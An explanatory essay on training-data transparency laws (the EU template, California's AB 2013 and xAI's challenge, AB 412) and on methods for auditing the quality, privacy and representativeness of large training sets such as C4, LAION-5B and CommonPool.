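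The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission asked these companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said it had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions.

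A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so the novelist could report a summary that lacks a list of domains.

Such pressure seems to work better on missing summaries than on vague ones. In August, the Dublin researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, their table also included DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. But developers kept releasing new models, and the number of missing summaries more than doubled over the same months. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra nine days after the first requests, but still listed types of site instead of the site names the template calls for.

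### California's looser duty

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories of information. They include:

- the sources of the data and the purpose each serves
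- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data
- whether it used synthetic data

The law requires more information than the EU template on some points, such as the purpose of each source, but it provides no standard form and lets developers choose how much detail to give. Shen and colleagues trace this to the bill's passage through the legislature in 2024. Supporters argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data an AI product was trained on. After industry groups objected, lawmakers changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", accepted ranges instead of figures, exempted uses such as flying aircraft,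 and limited the law to generative AI.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data, while xAI went to court to block the law instead. OpenAI's summary was short and listed public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It said that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material and that some include personal information. Anthropic provided the most detail and tried to cover every item. Shen and colleagues found none of the three summaries specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

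Google's wording is frank, but it covers every possibility, so it doesn't help any particular reader. Shen and colleagues describe a similar effect in food labelling. After US law required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, partly because declaring too much is less risky for a company than declaring too little. This left people with the allergy fewer products to choose from. Likewise, if every developer declares that its data may include copyrighted works, customers who want to avoid models trained on such works have no way to choose between them.

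The California law also names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An author could also sue under the unfair competition law, but she would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, not just because it trained on her books.

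### Contents without reasons

Better enforcement could fill in the missing domain names, but Orr doubts that a complete list would make developers accountable. A list shows what is in a dataset but not why, and the reasons determine whose writing a developer includes and whose interests it protects. Outsiders don't know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI prioritise pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also observes that people build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides the points where they could have chosen differently.

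Suppose a developer keeps only pages rated as well written by a filter trained on encyclopaedia articles. Forums where people on low incomes discuss their debts would mostly disappear from the training data. If a bank then used the model to read customers' letters, the model might handle letters from people who write like those forum users badly. A list of the remaining domains might show that the forums were missing, but not that a filter had removed them or that the developer could have set it differently.

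The original datasheets began with the reasons for creating a dataset. The EU template deliberately leaves out most reasons for selecting data, to protect trade secrets, but some developers give reasons anyway. Of the 27 releases in Islam and Zaman's study whose developers shared little beyond the weights, 14 included an adequate explanation of what the processing was for.

As Orr's remark about tidy descriptions implies, stated reasons have a weakness, because a developer can make up a respectable reason after the fact, as a credit officer or a language model can. A person with access to the data could at least compare a list of contents with the training set. The two kinds of disclosure work best together, because someone who can see that the forums are missing knows to ask why.

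Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, writing for Open Future, defend the summaries on different grounds. They accept that the template may not give individuals enough information to exercise their rights, and had proposed a stricter one with exact figures. They still expect complete summaries to improve public understanding of how companies build these models. They think all the major developers train on essentially the same material, everything they can get from the public web, so their lists of domains would be almost identical. Lawmakers might then spend less effort on tracing who used which work and more on ensuring that some of the money reaches the people and institutions that maintain public information.

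This is a good argument for publishing even a list that is no use to an individual novelist. Two complete lists from rival companies would be enough to start testing the prediction, but the Dublin researchers could not find even one in August 2026.

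## Arguments for withholding information

Developers publish little about their training data because a full account might help competitors, expose people whose records are in the data, or invite lawsuits. In some cases, a complete list of the data may be impossible to compile. Lenders have another reason to withhold their decision rules, because applicants who know the rules can adapt to them.

### Trade secrets: xAI's case against California

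xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 began to require public summaries of training data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the company asked a federal court on 16 January 2026 to suspend enforcement while the case continued. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argue that the law takes property without compensation, compels speech and is too vague to follow.

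The property claim concerns trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. xAI says that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets. Its lawyers argue that many developers might get legal data from the courts' own websites, but one that also found a less obvious source would have an advantage until rivals read its summary. xAI makes its employees sign confidentiality agreements and gives them access only to the datasets they need.

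xAI's bolder argument is that forced publication is an outright seizure, because a trade secret consists in the power to keep others out. In its more conventional argument, xAI asks a court to weigh the economic damage, the law's public purpose and what the company could reasonably have expected when it invested. xAI began developing models in March 2023, ten months before a legislator introduced the bill, and the law covers models released as far back as January 2022. xAI adds that consumers judge a model by how well it works, so only competitors would benefit from the details, and that the law gives companies no way to mark anything as confidential. It cites a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court found that a Massachusetts law requiring disclosure of cigarette ingredients was a taking.

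Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the best reply. He knows of no case in which anyone has won the bolder claim over a trade secret, and he doubts that a high-level summary would reveal one. A company with a clever new rule for filtering data can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule. xAI's own motion supports him. In a footnote, the company says that it posted a limited summary as a precaution and that this summary "does not reveal its trade secrets". However, xAI fears that California will find the summary inadequate and demand more.

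The *Monsanto* case also supports California's position more than xAI's lawyers suggest. Monsanto had given pesticide data to a federal agency, and the Supreme Court found that a taking could occur only for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. A company had no such claim if it submitted data knowing that the agency might disclose it. Likewise, a developer that releases a new model in California today knows that the law requires disclosure. Hattingh accepts that this argument is much weaker for models released before the law existed, since their developers can no longer choose not to release them there.

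Hattingh also disputes that the information is useless to the public. Collection dates can show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and the sources can help researchers estimate the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants text to make a model misbehave. Journalists and researchers can read summaries on behalf of consumers who won't read them. He concedes that the public's interest in this information is less obvious than its interest in food ingredients.

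### A right not to speak

The free-speech claim depends largely on which test a court applies. Lawfare and LawAI describe three:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Speech that a law regulates because of its content | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, which states rarely manage |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, going no further than necessary |
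| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A rational basis for the law |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that freedom of speech includes the freedom not to state facts, that California dictates what the summaries must contain, and that exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems favour some ideas over others. Its most useful precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content.

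Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. For instance, someone might want to know whether a developer trained a model on medical data before relying on its medical answers. Under the *Central Hudson* test, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win but not a likelihood. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than it needs to. He found the vagueness argument weaker, since the law lists twelve topics and xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

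*Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that, on the property claim, Bernal accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". To strengthen its claim, xAI would have to tell the court about a particular secret that the law would expose, which it could ask to do in confidence. xAI noted in its own motion that courts in copyright cases against AI companies have issued protective orders to keep training data from the public.

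xAI appealed. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports the company's argument that California had offered only "consumer curiosity" as its reason for the law, which even Bernal considered insufficient by itself. In reply, the state called transparency "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out its brief of 22 July supporting the law, which asks for a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about products. Another brief filed that day, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), denies that the disclosures are unduly burdensome.

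The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is hard for the state to answer because the law requires a summary to cover the twelve topics but does not limit it to them. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the main case until it does, and developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime.

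The judges could uphold some requirements and block others. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and financial risk. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine existing and future transparency laws, including those that don't concern training data. Hattingh thinks that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover catastrophic risks, are safer from such challenges, partly because they exempt trade secrets. But that exemption also gives companies a way to leave out whatever they call a secret.

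### Other people's records

A bank's training data describe its past borrowers, who may object if the bank shows their records to Alice. Grant and Wischik (2020), in *Show Us the Data*, argue that this makes privacy and explanation incompatible once a dispute reaches court:

1. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so nobody can explain its outputs without looking at the data.
2. A person who trusts the company may accept a general explanation, but a person suing it will demand proof that the explanation is true.
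3. That proof requires the training records in detail, and a claimant who suspects discrimination is unlikely to accept anonymised ones.
4. The records belong to other people's lives, and those people have privacy rights.
5. So the law can't give the claimant a proven explanation and also protect everyone else's privacy.

The second step has proved realistic. In the Austrian phone-contract case, the court's expert wanted the credit agency to support its explanation with other scores. The EU's highest court has since ruled, however, that a judge or data protection authority should see disputed material first. Grant and Wischik anticipated private review by a judge and secure data rooms, but were sceptical of both.

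The third step is overstated. Researchers compared paired loan files and showed, without opening any other borrower's record, that religion had changed a model's decision. An explanation of a refusal describes the finished model, so an expert can test it by running that model. The training records become necessary when a claimant asks why the model learned a rule, for example because she suspects that a debt collector supplied false reports. That kind of claim does conflict with other borrowers' privacy, and removing names may not resolve the conflict, since an employer, a postcode and a date of birth can together identify someone.

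Explanations can also leak information without a lawsuit. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in 2021 that feature scores calculated from a model's slopes help an outsider guess whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Training tends to make a model more certain about cases it has seen, so the slopes around those cases are often flatter. For an ordinary lender, a correct guess reveals only that someone once borrowed money, but if a company trained its model only on people in debt counselling, it would reveal that the person had been in counselling. This is a reason to choose the form of an explanation carefully. Telling Alice that she would have passed with debts at 25% of her income reveals far less about other people than giving her precise scores for every input, especially if she can request only a few explanations.

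### Gaming the criteria

Suppose a bank refuses any group of applicants with a default rate above 6%. It finds that applicants with a savings account default 4% of the time and those without one 10% of the time, so it lends only to those with an account. Having an account does not help anyone repay, but careful people tend to have one. Of every 100 applicants, 50 have an account. If the bank publishes its rule and 40 of the others each open an account with one euro in it, the bank should expect 6 defaults among the 90 account holders, 2 from the original holders and 4 from the new ones. That is a default rate of 6.7%, so the bank will now refuse the careful savers too.

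If the bank instead publishes that it refuses people with high debts, some applicants will pay off their debts. If debt does cause defaults, these applicants will then be more likely to repay a new loan, and the bank will gain good customers. Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation partly because it helps people plan in this way. Disclosure therefore makes decisions worse when people can change an input without changing the outcome it predicts, and helps when changing the input also changes the outcome.

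People can change many of a model's inputs either by improving what the input is meant to measure or by gaming it. A loan applicant could pay off her bank loans from her earnings, or with money borrowed from her brother, which would leave her owing just as much. Some Americans have even faked longer credit histories by paying strangers to add them to old credit card accounts.

Institutions can limit gaming without keeping all their decision rules secret. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight designed rules that account for how hard each behaviour is to fake, so that the rules keep working when everyone knows them. In a large field experiment in Kenya, these rules outperformed those produced by standard machine learning. A lender can also publish the criteria that people ought to meet while keeping its fraud checks secret. The argument from gaming is strongest for fraud checks,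 because criminals who know that a bank examines transfers above €10,000 will send €9,900.

Training data raise a similar problem, because a complete list of crawled websites would show an attacker where to plant text. The same list would help outside researchers look for planted text, so it is unclear whether secrecy makes a model safer overall.

### A list that may be impossible to make

California's Assembly Bill 412 (AB 412) would require developers to identify and disclose the registered copyrighted works they used for training. The bill stalled in 2025, but legislators were considering it again in June 2026. In Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that nobody could comply.

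Mullin's evidence is mostly about copyright registration. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works against which a developer could compare its data. Some owners can register a work without depositing a public copy, as software companies do with private code, so a developer may have nothing to compare. A web page seldom shows whether a photograph or poem is registered, and one image may be protected while the next is free to use. Mullin adds that large companies could hire staff to handle these problems, but volunteers and small firms that adapt an existing model could not. Amendments have exempted universities and government bodies, but not hobbyists or most non-profit groups.

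The bill's supporters say it would give creative workers some leverage against large technology companies, but that doesn't address the objection that the list can't be made. A better reply is to have the copyright holder start the search. The novelist could send the developer the text of her book and its registration number and ask whether the book is in the training set. The developer wouldn't need a register, and tools such as OLMoTrace already make quick searches for exact wording possible.

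Mullin's argument therefore defeats a requirement to provide a complete list, but not a duty to answer questions about particular works. Even that duty would be difficult to meet for someone who adapts another company's model and has never had the original data. The law could place the duty on the company that did the main training.

### The cost of an honest answer

American courts have not settled when training on copyrighted works is lawful. A developer may avoid a lawsuit by publishing only vague categories of training data, because naming its sources would give potential claimants the evidence they need. Under US law, a copyright owner who registered a work in time can choose statutory damages, which are normally at least $750 per infringed work. For 200,000 such novels, that comes to at least $150 million. The penalty for breaking AB 2013 is at most $2,500 per violation, so a developer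 unsure of its legal position has a reason to stay vague.

The risk of lawsuits explains why companies withhold information better than it justifies doing so. If the training was unlawful, authors get compensation by suing, and withholding the evidence defeats that purpose. If it was lawful, disclosure may still cost the developer years of legal fees, which is a fair complaint, particularly for a small company. But secrecy doesn't prevent every lawsuit. Mullin himself observes that content companies have had no trouble suing AI developers. Individual authors are more likely to need a public record before they can sue.

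Going to court does not guarantee a full answer either. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

### If only a regulator could look

Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators instead of the public could meet some of the public's interest in training data. This would remove most of the trade-secret objection, because rivals would learn nothing unless the regulator leaked the information or the law allowed the regulator to publish it. After *Monsanto*, a company could seek compensation if the government promised confidentiality and broke its promise. Disclosure to regulators would also largely remove the objection about gaming, since a regulator,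 unlike a loan applicant, has no reason to game a lending model.

A confidential report sends no message to the public, which weakens xAI's free speech complaint, but the law in *X Corp.* also required companies to submit reports to the state. Confidential disclosure protects privacy better than publication does, because fewer people would see the borrowers' records and those people would have a duty of confidence. But every extra copy can leak, so a regulator should take only the records it needs to answer its question.

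If a developer can't compile a list of every registered work for its website, it can't compile one for an agency in confidence either, although it could let the agency search the data. A confidential file would not help an author sue unless a court ordered its release. The regulator might take action itself, but a company that withholds evidence to prevent that is objecting to enforcement of the law.

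The novelist would lose most from such an arrangement, because she would not know whether her books were in the data, even though the agency would. Researchers would also lose something. Hattingh compares training data to an ingredient that scientists discover to be toxic only after the public knows it is there, and a regulator working alone may not think to test for the harm.

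## Measuring the quality of billions of training items

A regulator with a full copy of a training set would still have to judge whether the data were good. Data quality is a data set's fitness for a purpose, and people use the term for at least five different properties.

| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the items true and the labels right? | A loan record shows a default by someone who repaid |
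| Completeness | Is anything missing that the purpose needs? | A bank has no repayment record for the applicants it refused |
| Representativeness | Do the items reflect the people and situations the model will meet? | Nearly all the past borrowers live in cities |
| Lawful content | Is the set free of illegal or private material? | A collection of web pictures includes scans of passports |
| Usefulness for performance | Does training on the items improve the model's results? | A text collection has a million copies of one login notice |

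An item can have one of these properties and lack another. A job applicant's CV may be accurate but private, and a novel is mostly untrue but helps a model learn to write. GenLaw observes that developers who ask for "clean" data usually mean data that produce a good model, so they still have to decide what a good model is. A chatbot trained without abusive text may not write any, but it may also summarise an abusive article badly. A bank that used it to read complaints about threatening debt collectors would want it to recognise threats.

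### What a list of bad words removed

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages used to train several well-known language models. Its makers took the April 2019 release of Common Crawl, dropped fragments and placeholder text, and deleted every page containing any word on a list of obscene or offensive terms. The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Filtering by the list cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million.

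For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also used software that estimates which variety of English a text is in. Based on its estimates, the list had deleted 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

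The list probably reduced pornography in the collection, as C4's makers wanted, but it also made the collection less representative. Dodge and colleagues warn that models trained on such data will work poorly on text by and about the people whose pages were removed.

Their software for identifying African American English also had faults. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, all with some training in linguistics, to read texts from C4 that the same software had assigned to that variety. The readers found features of the variety in 44.7% of the texts classified with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those classified with at least 90% confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% figure therefore describes pages that the software classified as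 African American English, and losing some of them harmed nobody.

The main finding still holds after this correction. All the grammatical features that a separate program looks for, such as "he be driving", became rarer after the deletions. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English.

### What a sample can show

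Nobody can read ten billion documents, but a fairly small random sample can give a good estimate of a common fault. Suppose a checker reads 4,000 documents, the minimum in a Chinese standard for checks by hand, and finds that 160 of them, or 4%, are faulty. The usual formula for a 95% range is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the faulty share of the sample and *n* is its size. Here the square root is 0.0031, so the range is 4% plus or minus 0.6 points.

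| Faulty documents among 4,000 | Likely share of the whole set | Number in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.4% to 4.6% | 340 million to 460 million |
| None | Up to 0.075% | Up to 7.5 million |

The second row needs a different calculation because the formula gives a range of zero when the checker finds no faults. If a share *r* of all documents is faulty, the chance that a sample of 4,000 contains none of them is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.075%, so a sample with no faults can still come from a collection with millions of faulty documents.

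As with the earlier sample for Polish text, the size of the whole set makes no difference to these results, but halving the range takes four times as many documents.

However, an average can hide problems in small groups. Dodge and colleagues found that 0.07% of C4 was in African American English. At that rate, a sample of 4,000 documents would contain about three such texts, too few to judge their quality, even though the sample is large enough to estimate the overall fault rate. A checker could draw a separate sample from that group, but someone would first have to find the group's documents, and the software for doing so makes the mistakes described above.

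A sample also reveals only faults that the checker can recognise, such as garbled text. A wrong date in a plausible article is easy to miss, and checking the accuracy of 4,000 documents could take months of research.

### When the fault is too rare to sample

In 2023, an investigation confirmed 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public set of about 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, or about one in every 5.8 million. A random sample of 4,000 images would have had a 0.07% chance of including at least one, and a sample would have needed roughly 17 million images to have a 95% chance. A person viewing one image per second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to view that many.

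*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a more targeted search, for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Fortune (2023), the search began with a tip from another researcher, who had noticed suspicious keywords in the picture descriptions. Notebookcheck reports that Thiel and a team at the Stanford Internet Observatory first narrowed the set using LAION's own scores for sexual content.

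The team then compared the pictures' hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from each picture, with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that this allowed the researchers to work without viewing the material. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies of a file. Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike, so it can also find altered copies. To find unlisted images, Thiel used classifiers and looked for pictures that closely resembled known ones. Outside organisations checked these candidates. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

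LAION, the non-profit that built the set, withdrew it on 19 December 2023 and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) reports matching the old set against 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removing 2,236 links. That total includes the 1,008 confirmed images, and many of the remaining links were probably dead. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but it covers only images its partners already knew about, because hash matching cannot detect an image that nobody has listed.

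LAION also removed about 65 million pictures that had both a very high score for sexual content and suspicious words in their captions, or roughly 29,000 for every link the hashes had matched. Its original filters had missed the illegal links, and LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough.

The revision did not change copies of the old set that people had already downloaded, or models already trained on it, such as versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION published data that people who have the old set can use to find and delete the same items, but doing so is voluntary.

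### CVs and faces in CommonPool

Personal information is common enough to measure by sampling. DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B from 2023, has 12.8 billion captioned pictures. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million items, and looked for CVs and covering letters in four steps:

1. Software read the text inside each picture and searched for words such as "curriculum vitae". It flagged 3,770 pictures, of which 3,634 were still online.
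2. The researchers looked at these and kept the 805 that showed a legible document and were not obviously fake.
3. They searched the web for each person and required at least three matching details, such as a middle name, a job title and a city.
4. They scaled up the 168 documents that passed.

Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimated 168,000 documents in the whole set, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The range is somewhat wider than the simple formula gives because the team allowed for making several estimates at once. The true number is probably higher, since the keyword search missed some CVs and some real applicants have no public profile. The documents included home addresses, religion, disabilities, criminal records and the birth dates of applicants' children.

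CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces. In their own tests, the software found about 91% of the faces, and about 24% of the things it marked were not faces. To see what it had missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random pictures and inspected the 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face. Real people appeared in 854 of them, or 0.85% of the sample, which implies between 100 million and 119 million pictures with unblurred faces in the full set. Most of the faces were small, but many were clear. Faces that both detectors missed would add to the total.

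By the time of the audit, people had downloaded DataComp's data sets 2.2 million times. CommonPool, like LAION-5B, is a list of links, and 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked in April 2025. Developers who download the pictures in different years therefore train on different sets of pictures, and an audit describes only the version the auditors received.

### Counting everything

Computers can sometimes check every document in a text collection. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools to count and search the contents of ten collections totalling 35 terabytes. About half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and the English part of LAION-5B, were duplicates. In another collection, one website notice about registering to log in appeared 1.8 million times. Such findings also exposed bugs in the software used to remove duplicates from Dolma,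 a later collection.

Counting every item avoids sampling error but not errors made by the counting program. Elazar and colleagues searched for strings of digits that looked like phone numbers and checked 100 matches by hand in each collection. In RedPajama, 94 of the 100 were real phone numbers, but in the English LAION captions only seven were. Estimates of toxic language depended even more on the method. Across the ten collections, a classifier found toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents, while a search using a list of terms found it in 0.01% to 16.6%. The two methods must therefore have differed by a factor of about a hundred for at least one collection.

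Searching has a similar weakness, because it finds only what the searcher thinks to ask for. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) tested this on a standard collection with 301 queries. Keywords from the queries could reach 69.6% of the relevant documents on average. When a language model added synonyms and related terms, the figure rose to 85%, but the search then returned 3.8 million documents to find an average of 228 relevant ones. After further steps narrowed the results, the top 1,000 documents contained 39% of the relevant ones. An auditor whose search finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the material is absent.

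Few outsiders can run such searches. Ruckdeschel and colleagues report that the indexes behind *What's In My Big Data?* and a similar project either are no longer public or require users to host them. They know of only one public index of a full-scale training set, the one OLMoTrace uses.

### What a filter leaves and what it takes

Developers rely on automated filters to remove faulty documents, but a filter whose error rates seem low can still discard a great deal of good text. Suppose that 4% of ten billion documents are faulty, and that a filter catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly removes 5% of the sound ones. It would remove 360 million faulty documents and 480 million sound ones.

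| | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 400 million | 9.6 billion | 4% |
| Removed | 360 million | 480 million | 43% |
| Kept | 40 million | 9.12 billion | 0.4% |

A sample of the kept documents would make the filter look excellent, because it has cut the share of faulty documents to about a ninth. Only a sample of the removed documents would show that more than half of them were sound. If most of those sound documents came from one community, the filter would have had the same effect as C4's word list. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend that developers document what they exclude as well as what they keep.

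### Filters that learn what good text looks like

Many filters now use a learned model instead of a word list. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain the usual method. A developer picks a small trusted set, such as encyclopaedia articles, and trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every web page, and the developer keeps the top 10%, say. An ideal classifier would give each document the score

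score = *p*(trusted) / [*p*(trusted) + *p*(web)]

where *p*(trusted) and *p*(web) are how common that kind of document is in the trusted set and on the web.

The formula gives documents higher scores for being unlike the web, so it can rank a rarer type of document in the trusted set above a more common one. Suppose news reports make up 8% of the trusted set and 8% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 2% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the web. News reports score 0.5 and physics problems score 0.95, even though news is four times as common in the trusted set.

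Nait Saada and colleagues observed the effect in small models with 350 million weights. Models trained on more strictly filtered data generally answered more test questions correctly. But for most trusted sets, beyond some point, stricter filtering made the models worse at predicting the trusted text itself. With two of the sets, strict filtering left them worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered data.

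Nait Saada and colleagues also tried a more demanding test of quality. Training on clean text should sometimes prepare a model for messy text better than training on the messy text does, because clean text is easier to learn from. This held for mixtures of clean and deliberately corrupted documents, but not for documents that the filter had ranked as better and worse. They infer that the filter's scores are closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality. Such a filter can still improve a model's test results. A developer's statement that it "filtered for quality" may therefore be true of the model's performance without indicating whether the data is accurate or protects privacy.

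Filtering for a certain style affects whose writing is kept. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favoured text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Deas and colleagues estimated that 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb, a large web collection, were in African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational value, the share was 0.0009%, or about 16,000 of 1.8 billion documents.

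### Asking a model to judge

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes how FineWeb-Edu's filter was built. A large language model, Llama 3, scored pages for educational value from 0 to 5 against written criteria, and a smaller classifier then learned to copy its scores. The paper found that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia could raise its score enough to pass the filter. A false claim written in an encyclopaedic tone could benefit in the same way.

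Developers can score billions of documents by training a classifier on ratings from a judge model, but they then have to measure the quality of those ratings. People can check whether a detector missed a face by looking at the picture, but for educational value, the "right" answers are the judge model's own ratings. A low error rate therefore means only that the classifier's scores match the judge's.

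Researchers have looked for other checks. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares classifiers' scores with those of three language models from different companies. Agreement among them is somewhat reassuring, but the three models received a prompt like the one used for FineWeb-Edu and may favor the same kinds of text. The paper also trains new models on the filtered data and tests them, which is a more independent check but measures only performance. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares how different classifiers rank the same documents and examines the documents whose rank changes most. This can show whether a classifier gives high scores for good content, correct grammar or an absence of odd symbols.

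An auditor who uses a model to count faults has to correct for its mistakes. The filter in the table above would flag 840 million documents, or 8.4%, when only 4% are faulty. If the auditor knows the filter's error rates, the correction is simple:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (8.4 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 4%. But if the auditor believes the false-alarm rate is 4% when it is 5%, the estimate is 5.1%, which is about 110 million documents too many. Reading 4,000 documents carefully would have given an estimate within about 60 million of the truth. People therefore have to check the judge on a random sample of the same data, because error rates from another collection may not apply, as with the phone numbers in the LAION captions.

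Human checks work only where people can agree on the answer. Deas and colleagues measured agreement among their three readers on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.75 on whether a text had features of African American Language, but only 0.19 on whether it was appropriate for a language model to generate and −0.02 on whether it was stereotypical or harmful. A judge trained on such answers would have to match one reader's answer over another's, and its scores would not show that the readers had disagreed.

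## Proposals and laws on training-data quality

Lawmakers have set requirements for data quality even though it is hard to measure. The European Union requires makers of high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring models, to use good data, and China sets numerical limits on bad content in the training data for public chatbots.

### A quality regime separate from privacy law

Hacker (2021), a German law professor, argued in *A Legal Framework for AI Training Data* that EU law dealt properly with only some of the risks of training data, which he grouped under quality, discrimination and innovation. He proposed legal standards for the quality of data sets, with a particular focus on discrimination. Lawyers disagree about whether data protection law covers the data, but his standards would apply either way.

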